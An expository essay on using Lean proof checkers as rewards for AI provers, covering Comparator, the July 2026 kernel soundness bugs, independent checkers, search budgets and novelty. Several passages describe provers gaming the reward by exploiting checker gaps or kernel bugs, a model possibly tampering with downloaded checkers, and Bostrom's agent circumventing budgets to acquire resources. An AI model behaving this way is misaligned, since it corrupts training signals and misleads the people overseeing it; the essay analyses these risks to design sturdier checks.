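Most Lean users don't need all of this. The Lean Language Reference arranges the available checks in increasing order of strength:

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
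|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | Finds missing steps in the theorem itself and errors from faulty tactics | A `sorry` in an earlier lemma |
| List of axioms | Finds `sorry` anywhere in the proof, and invented axioms | A theorem that bypassed the kernel |
| lean4checker | Runs the kernel again on the compiled files | A doctored compiled file, or a statement whose meaning has changed |
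| Comparator with nanoda | Resists deliberate cheating and bugs in only one kernel | A wrong statement, or a flaw in the sandbox, in Comparator or in both kernels |

The manual reserves Comparator for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI". Training a prover is also a high-risk case.

### What a user still has to trust

Comparator takes the challenge file, the libraries it imports and the project's build instructions as given, so it can't catch a misformalization.

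The user must also not have compiled the solution, or any other untrusted file, in the same place beforehand, because that file could have altered the challenge. This condition is easy to break in training, where one machine may compile thousands of attempts in a row. A safer setup restores a clean copy of Lean and the challenge before each check.

Comparator can't judge answers that the prover is free to choose. Its documentation gives an example in which the prover has to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and prove that the answer is right. The prover could submit this:

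```lean
def answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := Iff.rfl
```

This amounts to answering that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Comparator accepts the proof because it is valid and uses no forbidden axioms. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, for every challenge of this kind. The prove-or-disprove format of FrontierMath Erdős avoids the problem.

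The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware have to work too. The developers' recommended command for starting Comparator already works around one known weakness in the sandbox. Comparator also relies on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a programmer describes letting a Claude agent attack a file-compression program written and verified in Lean. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found one in the runtime that affected every version of Lean up to that point.

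Rute argued in May 2025 that the developers should treat any failure of a tool like this as they would a kernel bug, even if the fault lies outside the kernel. His reasoning applies well to rewards, since a prover gets the same reward of 1 whichever part of the system fails.

The kernel is the hardest part to do without. Adamczewski and Bloom say they still trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox, and they call an accepted proof definitive rather than just evidence. A month before Epoch AI announced the benchmark's first results, the kernel turned out to have a bug that Comparator couldn't guard against.

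### The kernel bugs of July 2026

Lean 4.32.1, released on July 22, 2026, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. A program in that position could already cheat in simpler ways. Comparator was not affected because it never runs submitted programs alongside the kernel that makes the final check.

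A more serious bug surfaced three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in the kernel to prove False, the statement that can never be true. Any other statement then follows in one line:

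```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

So the file contained no information about the Collatz conjecture. The same trick could have "proved" the conjecture, or any other open problem.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, later published an account of the bug, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested types, such as a type of trees in which each tree contains a list of smaller trees. To process a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, but it failed to check some of the arguments when it did this, so a badly formed expression could go unnoticed. The part of Lean that processes ordinary definitions does check these arguments, so a file could trigger the bug only by running a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel.

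Unlike Hulin's bug, this one survived the export, and Comparator's replay accepted the false disproof. A week-old version of nanoda accepted it too. nanoda did check the arguments that Lean's kernel had missed, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the expression in the position that Lean's kernel left unchecked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 21 | Jeremy Chen reports the bug in nanoda, and a fix follows |
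| July 25 | Kumar publishes the false disproof |
| July 28 | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports the kernel bug |
| July 28 | Lean's developers propose a fix an hour after the report and release Lean 4.32.2 |
| August 10 | Lean 4.33.0 adds further repairs to the kernel |

The fix came quickly once somebody reported the bug, but the report came three days after publication, even though the conjecture was famous. A false disproof of an obscure conjecture about integer sequences would have attracted much less attention, and in a training run the model would have been rewarded for it immediately.

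More bugs emerged over the next two weeks. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list 12 changes to the kernel, including the July fixes. Five repair definite soundness bugs, one repairs a possible soundness bug, and the other six mostly add precautions. Besides the nested-type bug, one other bug affected Comparator users who did not also run an external checker such as nanoda.

Other proof assistants have similar problems. People working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant with a logic similar to Lean's.

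### Searching for bugs and learning tricks

People who used language models to look for faults found and reported most of the new bugs. In the DeepSeek and Meituan training runs, by contrast, nobody asked for exploits, but the reward reinforced them.

In the published cases, no prover learned to exploit a kernel bug during training. DeepSeek's and Meituan's provers exploited much simpler gaps, and a prover would be unlikely to hit the nested-type bug by accident because ordinary proofs can't reach it. So it is reasonable to worry more about the surrounding programs than about the kernel, at least at first.

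A language model may read about a published bug and then try it on a training system that still runs an old version of Lean. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that nanoda's bug had been reported days before, but he can't rule out that his model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find bugs of this kind. If he is right, a strong prover could find new ones without a published report.

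A proof is a file, so it is easy to check again after a bug in the checker is fixed. The official Lean kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers. A team that keeps its accepted proofs can therefore find false ones later by running a corrected kernel. This protects published results, but it doesn't undo what a prover has already learned from a false reward.

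### When a second checker helps

Suppose A and B are two checkers and an invalid proof counts as accepted only if both accept it. The probability of this is

**P(A and B accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)**.

If checkers A and B each accept 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs and their faults are independent, both accept only 1 in a million. If B's developer copied much of A's code, however, B might accept half of the invalid proofs that A accepts. Both would then accept 1 in 2,000, so adding B would only halve the risk.

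*Lean4Lean* (2024) presents lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean, as a way to bring back external checking. It argues that ordinary testing is not enough because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. However, lean4lean's treatment of nested types is ported from the official kernel, so both had the same bug in July 2026. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". nanoda didn't have the bug because its code is separate.

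Separately written checkers can still share misunderstandings. In the discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), Breitner explained that developers of new checkers have little to guide them except the official kernel's behaviour. It is sometimes unclear whether that behaviour is a rule of the logic or an accident of the code, so a developer who copies it may copy a mistake.

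Lean Kernel Arena's results show that faults cluster across checkers. By late November 2026, the Arena had tested 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, making 29 wrong acceptances in total, or an average of 0.3 per proof. Yet six checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Two of the six are versions of one program and two others have nearly the same name, but the six still appear to represent four separate projects, written in different programming languages. Some parts of Lean's logic seem hard to implement correctly, whoever writes the code.

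The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none of the 97. This is encouraging but is only weak evidence about undiscovered bugs, because many of the tests record old bugs that developers have since fixed. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* mentions two invalid proofs that nanoda once accepted. Because of one bug, nanoda compared certain imported rules with themselves instead of with rules it had worked out independently, so those rules always passed.

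The formula above also treats invalid proofs as random. A prover trying to cheat can look for a bug in each checker and put both exploits in one file, as happened in the Collatz disproof. Its success depends on whether both checkers have bugs it can find at the same time, much more than on how often each checker accepts random invalid proofs.

Suppose each checker has such a bug 10% of the time. Both are vulnerable 1% of the time if their bugs occur independently, but 10% of the time if they always share bugs. Before about July 21, 2026, the latest versions of Lean's kernel and nanoda were both vulnerable, so Comparator could have accepted a file like Kumar's even with nanoda switched on. After that date, an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) therefore recommend upgrading both.

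A Hacker News reader pointed out that upgrading also carries a risk, because if users automatically install the newest nanoda, a model could try to tamper with the copy they download. The reader suggested that such attacks might become more common than kernel bugs, but acknowledged not knowing what protections were in place.

A second checker can also reject valid proofs. lean4lean rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid tests, including a large one named navier-stokes-euler. If the reward requires every checker to accept, the prover may lose rewards for correct work. A better rule for open problems is to investigate whenever two checkers disagree, since one of them must be wrong. Developers also find bugs this way, and Lean's developers point out in a presentation (2026) that disagreements between kernels expose faults that neither kernel would catch alone.

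Processor time is rarely an obstacle to running a second check. nanoda checks Mathlib in about 16 minutes on the Arena's measure, less than half the time the official kernel takes. When an attempt costs hundreds of dollars, rechecking the few accepted proofs adds almost nothing to the total cost.

### A smaller kernel or more kernels

The Collatz case also renewed an argument about how much a kernel should contain. Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He argues for a simpler logic that needs a smaller kernel. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and he allows that someone may find a "monstrous" new one tomorrow.

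HOL Light, a proof assistant with a logic similar to Isabelle's, has a kernel that is a single file of about 500 lines, while Lean's fills a directory of C++ code, according to readers who discussed Paulson's post on Hacker News. HOL Light's kernel has no built-in support for recursive functions or for types such as trees. Programs outside the kernel construct these from simpler objects and use the kernel to prove that they have the right properties. A bug in one of these programs usually causes an error message, because the kernel still checks every step. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel handles recursive functions and tree-like types, so a bug in that code can produce a false theorem.

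The Collatz disproof fits this argument well. Lean's bug was in how it handled nested types, and nanoda's was in how it handled projections, which extract one component from a structured object. A kernel like HOL Light's has neither feature. Anyone who writes a new checker for Lean has to implement these features again and could make new mistakes.

Lean's large kernel can evaluate functions itself, which helps keep proof records short. Lean keeps a complete record of each proof, which another program can check later, while HOL Light normally produces only the theorem. If Lean's kernel couldn't evaluate functions, the record of a long calculation would have to spell out every step and could become enormous. Paulson's critics and supporters disagree about whether shorter records justify such a large kernel, and one reader wondered whether Lean's logic could work with an evaluator as simple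 as HOL Light's.

In skybrian's excerpts, de Moura instead concludes from the Collatz case that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He calls the fault an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The organization that develops Lean has promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. The Arena has already grown from five checkers in February 2026 to 36 in November, including one written in COBOL and another in TeX, but a quarter of the 36 accept at least one known false proof.

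The evidence supports both de Moura's approach and Paulson's. As de Moura's approach predicts, nanoda caught the mistake that Lean's kernel had made, but it also had a bug in a feature that Paulson would keep out of the kernel. A proof assistant could have both a small kernel, which leaves fewer places where a bug can produce a false theorem, and a second kernel, which makes such a bug less likely to go unnoticed.

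Teams that train provers on Lean can't easily switch to a smaller logic, because their formal statements and Mathlib depend on the existing one, but they can add nanoda to Comparator now. Paulson's argument is more relevant to someone designing a new proof assistant, because it is much easier to leave a feature out of a kernel at the start than to remove it once a large library depends on it.

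## How long to search, and what failure to find a proof means

A reliable kernel makes a reward of 1 more trustworthy, but most attempts on hard open problems earn 0, and better checking does nothing to explain why. There are four main explanations:

| Why no certificate arrived | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A proof exists, but the search missed it | GPT-6 Astra proved Erdős #548 in one attempt and failed in two others | More attempts, or a better prover |
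| The argument needs mathematics that Mathlib lacks | The unit distance problem, where an 18-page argument became 1.2 million lines of Lean | A larger library |
| The statement is false, and the search missed the disproof | The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939 to 2026 | More effort on the negation |
| The statement is independent of the axioms | The continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers | Only new axioms |

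The reward is 0 in every row, but whether to keep searching depends on why the search failed. Another attempt at #548 was worth paying for, while another attempt to prove or refute the continuum hypothesis would waste money.

### No program can say when to stop

Suppose a program B could take any statement s and return a number B(s) such that, if s has a proof, it has one of at most B(s) characters. Let each proof include a record of every step of its check, so that every check ends. Running the checker on every string of at most B(s) characters would then decide whether s has a proof.

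To see why this is impossible, take any computer program P and let s be the statement "P eventually stops". If P stops, a record of its run proves s. If P runs forever, s is false, and a sound checker accepts no proof of it. The procedure would therefore predict, for every program, whether it stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so B can't exist. If one could, someone could write a program that makes the prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

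A bound that depends only on the length of the statement is a special case of B, so it fails too. For any proposed formula, even 10^(10ⁿ) for a statement of n characters, some provable statement has a shortest proof that is longer.

Searching for a disproof at the same time doesn't give a limit on the search either. If some formula bounded the search for every statement that the axioms settle, a program could look for a proof and a disproof up to that bound, and if it found neither, the statement would have to be independent. The program could again decide whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do.

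The argument excludes only a stopping rule that is right for every statement. A rule that sometimes stops the search too early is easy to write, and every search budget is an example.

### Lean's axioms and the colours of the plane

Whether a statement is independent depends on the axioms. Mathematicians usually use ZFC, a list of set theory axioms that includes the axiom of choice. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that it is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent when we assume that any finite number of inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. The extra strength comes from Lean's universes, an endless series of types in which each contains the one before. It lets Lean prove, for example, that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove unless it is inconsistent. But it does not settle the continuum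 hypothesis.

A proof of independence can also be a certificate. In 2020 Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn published a Lean proof that ZFC neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis. A benchmark that accepts only a proof or a disproof of the original statement would give such a result no credit.

Of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom single out the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, a plane-colouring question whose answer is 5, 6 or 7, as possibly independent of ZFC. They also allow that it may have no single answer, since the number might depend on whether one accepts the axiom of choice.

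Lean accepts the axiom of choice. With that axiom, a 1951 theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős implies that if the plane needs 7 colours, some finite set of its points does too. That set would be a certificate, because a program could check the distances and try every colouring with 6 colours. A known colouring with hexagons shows that 7 colours are enough, so if the answer is 7, it has a proof.

If the answer is 5 or 6, a proof has to show that no finite set of points needs more colours. This is a claim about infinitely many sets, and nobody can rule out that it is true but unprovable. In that case, a prover might score 0 forever on at least two of the benchmark's three versions of the problem.

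Until recently the Riemann hypothesis was in a similar position. It says that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. A finite computation could confirm a counterexample, so the hypothesis could be independent only if it was true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof he developed with Claude. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis is not independent of them.

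Independence is a weak explanation for a failed search. Many open conjectures could be independent of the axioms, but there is rarely any positive evidence that they are.

### What 172 failed attempts show

Astra's 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the conjectures gave each of them between two and five tries, or about three on average. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is

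**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not excluded at 95% confidence | Cost at $300 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | $600 |
| 3 | 63% | $900 |
| 5 | 45% | $1,500 |
| 29 | 10% | $8,700 |
| 299 | 1% | $89,700 |

Three failures are thus compatible with a conjecture that Astra would resolve in as many as 63% of attempts. That figure is an upper limit for one conjecture, not an estimate. It could not plausibly hold for all 56, because 172 failures in a row would then be practically impossible.

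Pooling the attempts does not give a reliable limit on the success rate. The 172 failures would put the rate below 1.8% if it were the same for all 56 conjectures, but the five conjectures that Astra resolved had very different rates, from one success in three attempts to six in six. The pool is also biased because it includes only conjectures on which every attempt failed.

Astra resolved two conjectures, #548 and #571, exactly once in three attempts. A conjecture with a success rate of 1/3 has a 44% chance of exactly one success in three attempts and a 30% chance of none. So for every two conjectures with this rate that Astra resolved exactly once, we should expect roughly one that it failed to resolve. The 56 unresolved conjectures probably include a few that Astra could resolve with more attempts, and many that it could resolve very rarely or not at all.

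Attempts by the same model are also unlikely to be independent. Adamczewski and Bloom believe, after a superficial look, that Astra's two disproofs of #1 are essentially the same and that its six disproofs of #74 contain only three distinct arguments. A model that repeats ideas when it succeeds may well repeat them when it fails, so three failures may amount to fewer than three independent tests.

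Later solutions confirm that the failures were weak evidence about the conjectures themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had 17 conjectures with solutions by October 29, 2026, within two months of its release. Astra had resolved five of those 17, and at most seven of the others could lie outside the group of 56, so at least five of the 56 had solutions.

Experts' expectations aren't a reliable reason to stop either. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude and did not expect the methods to lead to a proof. Alpöge announced a proof three months later.

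Failing to find a solution is more informative when many of the problems may not have one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that "very likely at least 10%" and probably less than 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems can't be solved with an object that a program can check. Some of the objects may not exist, and others may be too large to check. The estimate combines very rough guesses about each problem.

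Suppose a share u of the problems is unsolvable and a model solves each of the others with probability p per attempt. After n failures on one problem, the probability that it is unsolvable is

**u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − p)ⁿ)**.

Epoch AI normally runs each model four times on a problem. Let p be the chance that one run solves the problem if it is solvable. If p is 1/3, four failures raise a 10% chance that the problem is unsolvable to 36%, and a 40% chance to 77%. If p is only 3%, four failures raise the 10% chance to 11% and the 40% chance to 43%. Failure by a weak prover is therefore almost no evidence that a problem is unsolvable, and every current prover may be weak on the hardest problems.

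The 10–40% range shouldn't be applied to FrontierMath Erdős, where a prover can also earn the reward by refuting the conjecture. A task there is unsolvable in principle only if the conjecture is independent of the axioms, which is probably much rarer than the absence of a suitable object.

### Fixed budgets, and effort on both sides

No rule can determine when a search has become hopeless, so a researcher has to decide how much to spend. A fixed budget per problem makes models comparable and prevents one hopeless problem from using all the money, but the result then depends on the limit. Of Astra's 14 successful attempts on the Erdős conjectures, ten cost less than $300 and the other four cost between $363 and $1,384, so a $300 limit would have cut off those four.

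The budget can affect how a model searches as well as when it stops. Because of the pricing error in the benchmark run, Astra's budget tool showed about $140 remaining when the model had spent its $300. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the model might have behaved differently if the tool had shown its true balance.

A researcher who doesn't know the right limit can start with a small one and double it after each failure. If a single run with budget b would succeed, the final run costs less than 2b and all the earlier runs together cost less than the final one, so the total is below 4b. For example, a budget that starts at $10 would reach $640 on the seventh run, enough for the $617 proof of #571. The seven runs would cost at most $1,270 in total. This guarantee assumes that a large enough run always succeeds, but Astra succeeded on #571 one time in three.

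Companies differ widely in how many problems they try and how much effort they put into each. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company's earlier effort on the Navier–Stokes problem reportedly cost millions of dollars. We learn little from such projects about the problems they leave unsolved. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on each. Outsiders can't count these failures without knowing which problems were tried.

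The money for one problem also has to cover two searches, one for a proof and one for a disproof. Splitting it equally costs at most twice as much as funding only the search that will succeed. Putting 90% into the search for a proof makes a proof cost only 11% more than if all the money went to that search, but a disproof then costs ten times what it would if all the money went to finding one.

Splitting effort unevenly between proof and disproof is worthwhile only if the researcher has good reason to trust the conjecture. Two of Astra's five resolutions were disproofs, and in both cases Erdős had expected the opposite. In #74, for example, he and two colleagues suspected that some very nearly bipartite graphs could still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that no such graph exists if the permitted departure from being bipartite grows slowly enough. An agent that can switch between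 proving and disproving as it learns more, as AlphaProof Nexus did on #125, does not have to fix the split in advance.

### The exclusion certificate for Erdős #647

Another response to a long run of zeros is to reward part of the answer. Erdős #647, also one of the 68 conjectures, shows how little a partial certificate may contribute to the whole. Let τ(m) be the number of divisors of m. The problem is whether any n greater than 24 satisfies

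**m + τ(m) ≤ n + 2 for every m below n**.

The number 24 itself does. According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 647*, Erdős thought it "extremely doubtful" that infinitely many numbers do.

Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647*, proved in Lean that there is no solution between 25 and 10⁹. Their method uses the fact that one value of m can exclude several values of n. Since 24 has 8 divisors, m = 24 gives 24 + 8 = 32, which is too large for every n from 25 to 29. Similarly, 28 has 6 divisors and excludes every n up to 31, and 30 has 8 and excludes every n up to 35. The certificate is a chain of 6,685,922 such values of m, which together exclude every n in the range.

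The kernel needs only a lower bound on the number of divisors of each number in the chain. The certificate lists the highest power of every prime below 1,024 that divides the number, and the kernel multiplies these powers and counts the divisors of the product. An early version ignored larger primes and got stuck at 69,030,671. The best number available was 69,030,650 = 2 × 5² × 13 × 61 × 1741, which has 48 divisors. Without the prime 1741 the count was 24, and 69,030,650 + 24 − 3 is 69,030,671, so the chain made no progress. Mian and Siddique fixed this by doubling the count whenever a factor is left over, which is valid because that factor shares no prime with the rest.

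Mian and Siddique say their contribution is "the trust base, not the range". Their theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Other people's computer searches go much further, to 10¹² directly and to about 9.17 × 10¹⁸ with an argument that reduces the number of cases. But those results depend on programs that no kernel has checked, and the Lean part of the longer search uses native evaluation and an extra axiom.

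Neither the certificate nor the longer searches settle the problem, because the next solution could be larger than any number tested. A claimed solution from January 2026, since withdrawn, tried to cover the untested numbers by asserting that the intervals overlap forever. Terence Tao pointed out that this was unproven and probably false, and the accompanying Lean file assumed it as an axiom.

If a trainer gave a prover one point for every factor of ten in the excluded range, the prover could earn more points by making the chain longer. Each additional point would require 6.5 to 7 times as many numbers. At 10¹² the certificate would need about two billion numbers, which Mian and Siddique consider out of reach for this format. The longer chains would use up the prover's computing time without showing anything about large n.

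A better partial target is a theorem that covers infinitely many cases. For example, Sayan Dutta showed that any solution above 84 must be a multiple of 2,520. This excludes more than 99.9% of all numbers, however large, and reduces the computation that later searches need. But someone has to think of such a theorem before a program can reward a proof of it.

The same difficulty arises with #7, which asks whether a finite list of repeating patterns, such as "every third number" or "every fifth number starting from 1", can cover all the integers if the spacings are different odd numbers greater than 1. *Kernel-Checked Exclusions for the Erdős-Selfridge Odd Covering Problem* (2026) proves in Lean that the least common multiple of the spacings in any such covering must exceed 10,000. Its conclusion states that exclusions of this size will not settle the problem.

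### Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis example

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI system whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. It converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. Harming people is not part of its goal, but more computing improves its chance of reaching the goal, and the goal sets no limit on how much to use.

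The stopping argument strengthens the example. An agent that will stop only when further search is certain to be useless has no general rule for recognizing when that is. If the hypothesis had been independent of the agent's axioms, the agent could have kept acquiring hardware forever.

Requiring a certificate changes the agent's task from finding out whether the hypothesis is true to producing a proof or disproof that the checker accepts. This task has a definite end if such a proof or disproof exists. Until the agent finds one, it has the same reason to acquire resources as it did under the original task.

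A system may also have a reason to keep acquiring resources after it finds a proof. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might keep acquiring resources to check its count, because it would never be certain that it had succeeded. A formal proof leaves similar doubts about whether the checker's kernel and hardware worked correctly and whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

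The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. After a day, the communities declared "full confidence" and stopped. People stop when a further check isn't worth the trouble, but an agent that counts only the chance of error, and gives no weight to the resources used, would always prefer one more check.

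A search budget limits how long an agent searches, but without a certificate it doesn't limit the chance that the agent's answer is wrong. An agent that had to answer by a deadline could have called the Riemann hypothesis true at any time since 1859. It might have been right, but its answer would have given no one a reason to believe the hypothesis.

Together, the two resolve most of the example. The agent either submits a certificate within the budget or reports that it has none, and the task ends either way. The drawback is that some provable statements will remain open, as at least five of the 56 conjectures did after Astra's attempts.

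This works only if the budget constrains the agent. A limit on metered spending doesn't cover computers the agent obtains elsewhere, and the meter can be wrong, as it was in the FrontierMath Erdős run. If the agent still wants the answer for its own sake, it has a reason to get around the budget. Bostrom's example is about what the agent wants, and a certificate and a budget change only what it has to submit and what it may spend. They are a good answer for someone designing a search, as long as the limit is enforced from outside, but they don't make an agent with an unlimited goal safe.

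## What an accepted proof leaves to be judged

If a formal statement matches the original problem and a sound checker has accepted a proof of it, the statement is a theorem. People still have to judge four things that don't affect the reward: whether the theorem is new, whether it matters, whether anyone understands why it is true, and how much of the work the AI system did alone.

### Proofs that were already in print

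In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle formalized them in Lean. One of them, #397, concerns the numbers C(2n, n), which count the ways to choose n things from 2n. It asks whether a product of some of these numbers equals a product of different ones in only finitely many cases. The answer is no, because for every whole number a above 1, with c = 8a² + 8a + 1,

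C(2a, a) · C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) · C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) · C(4a, 2a) · C(2c + 2, c + 1).

For a = 2, this gives 6 · 924 · C(98, 49) = 20 · 70 · C(100, 50). A reader can check the general identity with a few lines of algebra, since C(2n + 2, n + 1) is 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1) times C(2n, n). But the problem was not really open. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that it had appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

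Lean accepts such an identity whether the prover invented it or copied it. The reward R(s, p) depends only on the statement and the submitted file, and the file need not show where its argument came from. A program could check whether Mathlib already has the theorem, but most published mathematics isn't in Mathlib. A retrieved proof is still a proof, so a formal proof doesn't seem to settle whether an AI system proved a result or merely retrieved it, although *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says it does.

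The best-known confusion of this kind began in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found published papers that already solved them, and no Lean proofs were involved. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but a formal proof of each result would not have shown that the model had found the solutions in the literature.

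Only a literature search can show that a result is old, and a search that finds nothing may have missed an earlier proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted their agent's 44 OEIS results only after people had looked for earlier proofs. Terence Tao's public wiki on AI contributions to Erdős problems separates solutions that AI systems produced from uses of AI to search the literature or formalize known proofs. Among the solutions, it separates problems for which a later search found an earlier solution from those for which no earlier solution has been found. It also records whether a solution is full or partial and whether people contributed to it.

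A result can also be partly new. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as legitimate research. Unpublished work makes novelty even harder to judge. After OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August 2026, all with Lean proofs, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work, according to Liu.

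### Evidence about the system

An accepted proof is also weak evidence of how capable the system is. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that companies' usual announcements report successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, don't say how much people guided the system, and leave it unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

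OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 addressed some of these. As International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports, the company disclosed how many problems it had tried but did not publish its prompts. The table compares the release with FrontierMath Erdős, a fixed benchmark:

| Tao's concern | OpenAI's release | FrontierMath Erdős |
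|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures | The number of problems tried, but only the results that the company judged significant | Results for every conjecture |
| Undisclosed cost | Estimates of computing use | A fixed budget, and the cost of each success |
| Human guidance | Prompts not published | A published setup with no human help |
| Overlap with the literature | Better citations promised for future releases | Only problems that Bloom believed to be open |

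A fixed benchmark removes the first three shortcomings. It also lets researchers compare models on the same problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom add as a fifth requirement. They address the fourth shortcoming by choosing problems with no known solution, so a model should have none to copy. An overlooked solution is unlikely for most problems on their list, which have received decades of attention, but much more likely for obscure problems such as #397. The protection also weakens over time, because later models may train on solutions that have since appeared.

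A finished proof may not show whether a human guided the search for it. Liu describes an experiment with Pharos, an agent that ran on GPT-6 Astra and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Without help, Pharos took 19 hours and 57 minutes to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry. With an expert's hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes. A reader couldn't tell from the proof alone which run had received hints, though one run of each kind is too few to measure how much the hints helped.

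Some teams therefore report autonomy separately. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that solved eight problems, sometimes with strategic advice from people. Its developers classified six of the solutions as publishable research and five as essentially autonomous. They later ran the system on 420 problems from papers at STOC, a computer science conference, and marked 41 outputs as promising. After checking carefully and asking authors of the original papers to confirm the results, they reported only four problems as solved.

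### What the disproof of Erdős #1 left unclear

Astra's disproof of Erdős #1 shows how much can remain to be understood after Lean accepts a proof. Erdős conjectured that if a set of n positive whole numbers has no two subsets with the same sum, its largest member N is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In 1998 Tom Bohman found such sets with N about 0.22 · 2ⁿ.

A short argument shows how much smaller N could possibly be. If a random subset includes each member of A with probability 1/2, the variance of its sum is at most nN²/4. But the 2ⁿ sums are different whole numbers, so their variance is at least (4ⁿ − 1)/12, the value for consecutive numbers. Comparing the two gives

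**N ≥ √((4ⁿ − 1) / (3n))**, or about 0.58 · 2ⁿ/√n.

Erdős and Leo Moser first proved a bound of this order, and Erdős hoped to remove the √n. Astra proved that it cannot be removed, because for every ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large values of n that have a suitable set with N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ.

The proof did not show how large n must be for a given ε. A reader could not use it to find when N first falls below 1% of 2ⁿ, or to tell whether N can get close to the lower bound or only slightly below a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably give a bound on n. The formal statement didn't require one, so adding it would not change the reward.

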